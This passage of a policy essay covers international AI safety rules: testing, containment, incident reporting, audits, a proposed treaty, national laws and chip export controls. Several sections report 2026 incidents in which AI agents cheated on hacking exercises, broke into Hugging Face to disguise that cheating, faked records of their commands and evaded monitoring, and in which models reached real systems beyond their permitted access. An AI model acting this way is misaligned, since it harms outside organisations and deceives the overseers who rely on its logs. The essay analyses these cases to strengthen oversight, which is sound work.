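Both positions have drawbacks. If no developer can make a strong safety case, Miotti and Wasil's rule becomes a ban, or regulators under commercial pressure start accepting weak cases. Righetti's trial takes time and needs a finished model, and a trial about biological weapons doesn't test for loss of control. It seems reasonable to put the burden on the developer before a larger training run, when delay does little harm, and to use Righetti's tests to win support for stopping a model that already exists. Either way, the government needs people who can judge the evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold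 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also puts the responsibility on developers, but adds that states must build the capacity to evaluate what companies tell them.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A rule has to list the abilities it covers. One widely used list, from Toby Shevlane and others, includes cyberattack, deception, manipulation, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, a system's awareness of its own situation, and its ability to spread copies of itself. To comply, a developer would have to hand over test results for each ability, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

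A developer would also have to test for dangerous capabilities with the model set to high reasoning effort. In its August 2026 update on the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said that it measures dangerous capabilities at the highest reasoning effort, to find the upper bound, and everyday safety at the lowest setting, which most people use. If a treaty let developers choose the setting, they could get reassuring results by testing for dangerous capabilities at low effort.

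The timing of tests also matters. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks come earlier, while a company is using the model internally. A misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) might run unauthorised copies of itself or corrupt the model meant to replace it. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's business is external testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the events of July 2026 support its point about timing.

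A duty to run these tests can't be stronger than the tests themselves, which remain the least mature item on the list.

### Guarding the weights and containing the model

Developers would have to protect model weights, source code and training data from theft. They would demonstrate this through an audit of the company's computers and buildings, similar to the cybersecurity inspections of American nuclear plants. Scholefield and colleagues count this among the duties that states could introduce soonest, because other dangerous industries already accept it. But such audits focus mainly on intruders from outside, so they could miss a problem that starts inside, as the one at OpenAI did in July 2026.

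OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, took part in the investigation.

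About 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could pass off their cheating as honest work. They did this to guard against a possible check on how they had found the answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

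OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers in charge. According to OpenAI's own report, as described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

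Anthropic then searched its own records and found failures with a more ordinary cause, a configuration mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems on four occasions, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the mistake had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

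Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentions an incident at the British AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after staff deliberately gave it internet access for a test. A public institute with expert staff therefore had trouble with containment too, which complicates proposals to have such institutes do most of the testing.

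In all of these cases, the evaluation itself was the dangerous activity. The testers wanted to know how well the models could hack, so they ran them without the usual safeguards. An agreement that requires more capability testing would create more of these situations, so it should also require containment during the tests.

Containment is much easier to check than capability. An inspector can ask whether anyone tested the barrier before the run, whether an alarm can stop the model automatically, and how long a person took to respond. Anthropic has since built an automatic monitor that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When the company re-examined recent internal tests, it found further configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

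A rule that requires developers to keep logs should also require that the models being logged cannot write to them. At OpenAI, agents worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found such fakes, all small in scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the investigators did not see agents succeed in altering the original records from which the transcripts came.

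### Reporting incidents

Scholefield and colleagues want to require companies to report harm caused by AI and to let citizens report it too. They expect many governments to act only after concrete harm, so reports would also build support for stricter rules. A regulator could check compliance using a company's incident log and the date of each report.

But a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident is of little use if the company isn't looking for incidents. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. Anthropic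 found no other incidents as serious. A useful reporting duty would require developers to search for incidents and to report how they searched.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to routinely log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth. The investigators, ideally independent of the company, would examine what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

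### Outside auditors

Merlin Stein and others, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, propose dividing audits by risk. Private auditors could run many routine tests that need only ordinary user access. Public auditors with security clearances would handle the critical risks, which may require examining a model's internal workings. So far, most of the deeper access has gone to nonprofits and private firms, by invitation.

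OpenAI let the three METR and Redwood investigators work on its premises for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR took no payment apart from roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation would cover. The investigation left out the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the planned repairs. The investigators also couldn't query the internal model responsible for most of the activity. They had so much to read that they had to delegate much of it to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

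METR also acknowledges that a wish not to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next incident influenced its judgement while it drafted the report and negotiated redactions. It stands by its conclusions. An auditor that companies were legally required to admit would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

Anthropic has offered outside evaluators more access. Its agreement with METR to investigate the Claude incidents runs for an initial eight weeks and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like that of employees. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*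 (2026) reports that it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers who trust METR can still learn from its conclusions, but a government that doesn't, such as a rival in the same treaty, has little evidence by which to judge them.

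OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) plans for six people to spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. They will test specific claims, for example that training did not reward such behaviour and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building all such assessments around a developer's safety claims, which would amount to having an outsider try to refute the safety case.

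The terms also restrict what the assessors can publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research as saying that it cannot use what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, another nonprofit, which has six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model, so under these terms Transluce could not have told the public what it found about that model. An unredacted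 report would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outsiders employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share that view. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker.

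Companies would still have secrets worth keeping under an agreement between states, but the agreement could require the unredacted report to go to a public institute instead of the company's own board. Somebody with the power to act would then see the evidence, and compliance would be simple to judge from the auditor's list of what it had requested, received and been refused.

### The decision to continue, and the power to pause

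The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty of Scholefield and colleagues brings most of these duties into one agreement. It would ideally apply to companies and governments alike, for civilian and military systems, and they think it needs both the United States and China to be effective. The central role goes to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test models. They would choose the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it, revise it and add other measures if they saw fit. Above the threshold, the treaty has these provisions:

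- The institutes or other public bodies test models at intervals during development, with access to their internal workings.
- The institutes may demand a safety case showing that risks stay below quantified levels.
- Developers undergo audits of their security, their risk management and their safety culture, meaning whether staff really do put safety first. Accredited private firms could do this work.
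- Cloud companies identify their customers and report their use of compute to a designated authority.
- States check compliance by tracking chips and data centres and by inspection, possibly through an international body.

Unlike several of the proposals it draws on, the treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory.

The institutes must be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse. If they find the risk unacceptable, the member states must ensure that development pauses. Scholefield and colleagues describe this as a network of institutes with authority to pause development, but the states would enforce the pause. The US and Chinese governments, for example, would each have to stop companies in their own country.

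The wording is unclear about what happens when an institute is not convinced that a model is safe but also cannot determine that it is dangerous. The first clause suggests that the developer must then stop, as Miotti and Wasil would want, while the second provides for a pause only after the institute finds the model dangerous. Given the state of the tests, institutes would often be in this position.

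The provisions also don't specify how many institutes must agree, or what happens when two disagree. Marta Ziosi and others, also cited in the review, expect that an institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country. Other institutes would then have to accept its results, even when the model belonged to a national champion. China had no official institute when the treaty was drafted, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

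The treaty has two surprising omissions, given the incidents of 2026. It doesn't include containment during testing, though a good security audit might cover it, and it treats incident reporting only as a measure that states should introduce beforehand. These two duties bear most directly on what went wrong, and neither depends on measuring how dangerous a model is.

Negotiators could use that to narrow the gap in the pause clause. An institute could order a pause when a model has escaped a test and the developer cannot explain how, or when a developer has hidden an incident or refused an auditor the access that the rules require. Institutes can establish these facts without determining what the model can do, but they would still need capability tests to decide whether a well-contained model is safe to release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests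 that a duty to prove safety could encourage developers to release models in phases, which would let a regulator watch a limited release before allowing a wider one. A regulator has no such chance to reconsider with an open-weight model, so it has to base its decision on tests done before release.

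## Which standards could the United States, China and other states accept?

Governments have already written some of these duties into law and persuaded companies to promise others. Negotiators could start with the duties that the United States, China and the European Union have in common. They have less in common than the official language suggests, because Chinese regulators wrote their AI rules mainly to control the content that chatbots produce, while lawmakers in California and Brussels also wanted to prevent catastrophes.

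### Promises in Washington

American commitments at the federal level are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the Accord applies to today's frontier models.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure the models do not break into outside systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board hears from the internal team and the auditor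 or evaluator, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

Large companies already organise their financial audits much like this. The arrangement can show whether a company follows its own controls, but none of the four layers sets a limit on risk or requires a company to withhold a model that exceeds one. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies will help write the rules that their auditors apply.

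Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The text allows for later laws, and the signatories disagree about whether any are needed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

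The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House task force on AI. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with no penalty for being late. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026) adds that they will publish a roadmap for cyber and biological safety controls by the same day and set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews. The auditors will therefore start work about a month before the minimum standards are due.

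The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It had 120 days from the start of October to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), so its findings should arrive at about the same time as the companies' standards.

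An earlier executive order, from June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to a frontier model for thirty days before release. Officials would use the time to look for cybersecurity threats, according to Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes some continuity with the Biden administration, which obtained voluntary promises of safety testing in 2023. Both administrations asked developers to test their models but did not require it, though they agreed on little else about AI.

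### Law in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter predecessor a year earlier, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

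Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as critical only if it kills or injures someone, and no deaths or injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Because some of the agents faked records of their commands, the attack might qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A reporting duty should define critical incidents broadly enough to clearly include such an attack.

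The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers must also protect their models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

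A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale harmful manipulation. They must report to the AI Office before putting a model on the market and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. After an incident, they must file a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

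The EU AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU. A Chinese laboratory that releases a large open-weight model there has the same main duties as OpenAI, so the Act is the closest thing to a common legal standard for American and Chinese developers. However, the most efficient Chinese models may fall below its compute threshold.

### China's filing system

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the Chinese public. They exempt laboratories that develop models without offering them to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The national standard for the assessment deals largely with content, including political material, discrimination and violations of privacy. Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated content.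 An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks but gives frontier developers no specific duties.

Chinese documents about catastrophic risk are mostly guidance. In September 2025, a national standards committee and other bodies issued the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as risks and proposes a way to grade risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised through an industry alliance to set up safety teams and test their models by attacking them. These commitments are similar to what the American companies promised in the Accord.

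Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, had joined American companies that May in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. On paper, this is a stronger promise than the Accord contains.

China's filing system also lets officials block an AI system before its public release, a power that neither the US federal government nor California has. Chinese regulators could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the existing assessment without creating a new institution, though the assessment has so far served a quite different purpose.

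### Where the rules overlap

The table compares the main duties. "Law" marks a legal obligation, and "voluntary" covers company promises, official guidance and the EU's code.

| Duty | US federal government | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess catastrophic risks | Voluntary | Law | Law | Voluntary |
| Test before release | Voluntary | Law, but the developer designs the tests | Law | Law for content; voluntary for catastrophic risks |
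| Give the government access or results before release | Voluntary | No duty | Voluntary | Law for many public services |
| Use an outside evaluator | Voluntary | No duty, but the developer discloses any use | Voluntary | No duty |
| Protect the model from theft | Voluntary | Law, through the developer's published plan | Law | Law, through general cybersecurity rules |
| Report serious incidents to the government | Not among the Accord's four layers | Law | Law | Law for cybersecurity incidents |
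| Obtain approval before training | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |

Incident reporting is the most promising common standard. California, the EU and China all require some form of it, and governments can adopt it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. However, none of the Accord's four layers provides for incident reports to the US federal government.

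Testing before release could be a second area of agreement if a treaty named the dangers to test for. A Chinese provider tests whether its chatbot produces forbidden political content, while a developer in Europe tests whether its model could help someone make a weapon. A clause that required only "safety testing before release" would let each side carry on as before. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in both the European code and the Chinese framework, so negotiators could copy them from documents that officials on both sides have already approved.

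Rules in California, China and the European Union are all weak on models that companies use only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. California asks for summaries of the risks these models pose, but Chinese measures exempt them and the European Act deals mainly with models on the market.

No government in the table requires approval before training or limits training compute. The strict proposals therefore have no national law to build on, and a government that accepted one would have to impose a new kind of requirement on its companies.

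### What scientists from both sides have endorsed

Scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. Chinese and Western researchers draft joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of China's leading computer scientists.

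Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed five red lines. No AI system should be able to:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm; or
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

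To enforce these lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a compute or capability threshold. They also proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether its regulation met common standards, as judged by an international audit. The signatories included Chinese scientists, and their proposal is essentially the certification scheme that Robert Trager and others designed.

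In Venice that September, the group asked states to agree on a minimal set of preparations, including registration, disclosure and tripwires. A tripwire is a warning sign chosen in advance, such as a test result, that triggers an agreed response. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 called for developers to provide safety assurances before deployment and for governments to make the red lines specific and verifiable.

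The Beijing red lines still need work. Several concern what a system is able to do, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that frontier models are already close to the line on cyberattacks, or over it. If governments adopted the current wording, they might have to withdraw products that companies already sell. Governments could more easily accept a line about what developers allow, such as a ban on running a model with strong hacking abilities unless the developer has tested its containment. This would give less protection, because the model's weights would still contain those abilities.

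The statements show that experts in both countries can agree on fairly demanding rules, but they are weaker evidence that the governments could. The participants chose to attend and were already worried about the risks, and none of them had to answer to a defence ministry or an AI company's shareholders. Some of the Chinese participants advise their government, so the ideas have at least reached officials.

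### What rivals could safely share

Even governments that want common standards may fear that working on them will help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work in four fields would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do harm, for example by tampering with shared software. The fields are verification, shared protocols and best practices, research infrastructure, and evaluations.

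They find verification and shared protocols the most suitable. A method for checking a rival's compliance is useful only if both sides understand and trust it, so each has a reason to develop it openly. A protocol, such as a procedure for responding when a model escapes a test, can describe what staff should do without revealing how the model works. Evaluations are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a rival can learn from the results what a country's best model can do.

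The distinction matters for the talks between Washington and Beijing because "testing" belongs partly to both fields. The two governments could exchange rules on how to isolate a model during a hacking test, how long to test it and who must be on duty. They would have good reason not to share the hacking exercises or the scores. Most of the failures in the summer of 2026 involved the isolation and supervision of tests, so these rules are some of the most useful information to share as well as the safest.

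### The dialogue and the incident channel

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) attributed these terms to a White House fact sheet, which also stated that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same arrangements but still called the technology AI.

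The Chinese report calls the November meeting the "next round" because American and Chinese teams had already discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the one-page Chinese statement had few details.

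Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, nobody had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Chinese state media have been more specific about what the channel should cover. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) named three topics for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, drawing on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. The governments would discuss how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a "major" risk or a serious loss of control. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and the consequences for failing to report. China would also want more countries to have a voice. Because the account is linked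 to the state broadcaster, the list probably reflects positions Beijing was happy to make public.

If the Hugging Face attack had hit a Chinese company instead, the American government could not have warned Beijing during the week or so before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Even after that, the warning would have depended on OpenAI's willingness to tell Washington. The channel will carry few warnings unless both governments require their developers to look for incidents and report them.

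### What November produced

In a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest step towards a common standard, and testing practices are among the safer things for rivals to share.

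When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Neither government has explained how this would work, Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This agreement extends a November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

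These results came from the leaders' meeting, and it remains unclear whether officials held the separate round of dialogue they had promised for November. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that round as scheduled for later in the month. No agreed list of reportable incidents, grading of risks or exchange of testing methods has emerged from it. The precedent is discouraging because the Biden administration held only one formal session on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024.

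In the same Caixin article, Gilad Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but points out that an incident channel helps only after something goes wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would take them from exchanging information to setting standards, but he thinks an idea that has become American policy is an obstacle.

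### How close is an agreement?

Optimists can point out that the Accord and the incident channel both came less than three months after the summer's break-ins. The two governments have talked about AI at successive summits, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 in Miami. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Companies in both countries have also made similar promises, so some of the drafting is done.

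But Trump has rejected turning promises into rules. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They had taken much the same positions in Washington in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi can easily call for safeguards while the United States refuses them. Chinese law sets no binding limits on catastrophic risk, so nobody knows how much China would accept if the United States changed its position.

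Others, including Scholefield and colleagues, think many governments will act only after serious harm, and the nuclear record partly supports them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later.

The events of 2026 offer limited support for the view that governments respond more strongly as the harm grows. AI agents broke into real organisations, and governments responded with a hotline and voluntary audits. Binding rules might therefore require a more serious accident. Waiting for one would be a poor strategy, because a disaster could just as easily divide the United States and China, especially if each blamed the other's models. Bessent has already said that America's technological lead is the best defence against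 "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

There is also evidence that the blocs are moving apart. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it wanted to build its own supply. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. China has also promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization. If each side builds its own chips and institutions, the United States will have less to offer China for accepting rules and less to withhold if it refuses.

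Rivals can still reach a narrow agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline and the test ban while they were enlarging their arsenals, because both governments feared an accident. Washington and Beijing seem to be in a similar position on AI. A shared definition of a reportable incident, a deadline for reporting one and common rules for containing models during tests look possible without trust or a change in American policy on global regulation. Approval before training, compute limits and foreign inspectors do not look possible under the present administration.

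Other governments, including California's, don't have to wait for the United States and China. The EU can enforce its AI Act against American and Chinese developers, and countries with smaller markets could copy its reporting rules. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow, but that his state could build trust and a framework with China before others joined. California can't bind the country to a treaty, but most leading American developers have their headquarters there, and its legislature could widen the definition of a critical incident without approval from Washington or Beijing.

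## What would states promise not to spread?

Some governments already limit the spread of AI technology, but not under an agreement that includes their rivals. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of the machines that make them. None of them has offered to lift the restrictions if China holds its AI developers to an agreed standard. An agreement could include that offer, but its members would first have to decide what to withhold. They could withhold chipmaking equipment, chips, rented computing power, model weights and training know-how, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to withhold.

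### Chipmaking equipment

A factory making the most advanced AI chips needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, along with design software, wafers and precision optics from a few other firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have three or fewer. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the strict draft treaty, also points to high-bandwidth memory, a component that comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

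A promise to withhold chipmaking machines would be the easiest to keep, because few companies sell them, they are enormous, and they need regular servicing by the manufacturer's engineers. They spread mostly through legal sales of older models, which Chinese firms have used to make better chips than observers expected. Some knowledge also leaves with engineers who change jobs. The main risk is that the Dutch or Japanese government could lift its restrictions because they cost its own companies sales.

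### Chips

The American government can control where most advanced AI chips go, even those made in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology. Belfield estimates that advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them need not affect phones or laptops.

But some chips get past the controls. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion to China and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he did believe smuggling was happening. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is about sixty times the power that Sastry and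 colleagues calculated for a cluster of 20,000 top-end chips.

The public evidence from Nanos and colleagues comes from trade statistics. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. However, the servers traded through Malaysia and Indonesia have an implied average price of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI systems. Nanos and colleagues write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells its fuller data, and some of their sources are private. Still, even a much lower figure would undermine Belfield's 2024 judgement that diversion was relatively small and insignificant.

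Chips also reach China legally. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, replaced its presumption against certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. The conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

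If the United States had promised other countries that it would withhold such chips, it could not have made this deal on its own. That may be why its allies would want an agreement and Washington might not.

### Rented computing power

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without any chip crossing the Chinese border. American rules dealt mainly with physical shipments until 19 November 2026, when a new rule on remote access took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

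Under the American rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone supplying controlled chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have ninety days to obtain a licence.

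The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100s. At half their top speed, these chips would take about fifteen days to perform 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for a training run. The American rule is therefore aimed at frontier competitors and would still allow many runs that MIRI would prohibit. Another gap, Nanos and colleagues point out, is that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

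Under an agreement, renting out chips has one advantage over selling them, because the owner can cut off a renter's access at once. States could keep a promise to withhold large cloud capacity if providers knew who their customers really were. A customer can hide behind a subsidiary or split its work among unconnected providers, so keeping the promise would also depend on how well governments share records.

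### Weights and know-how

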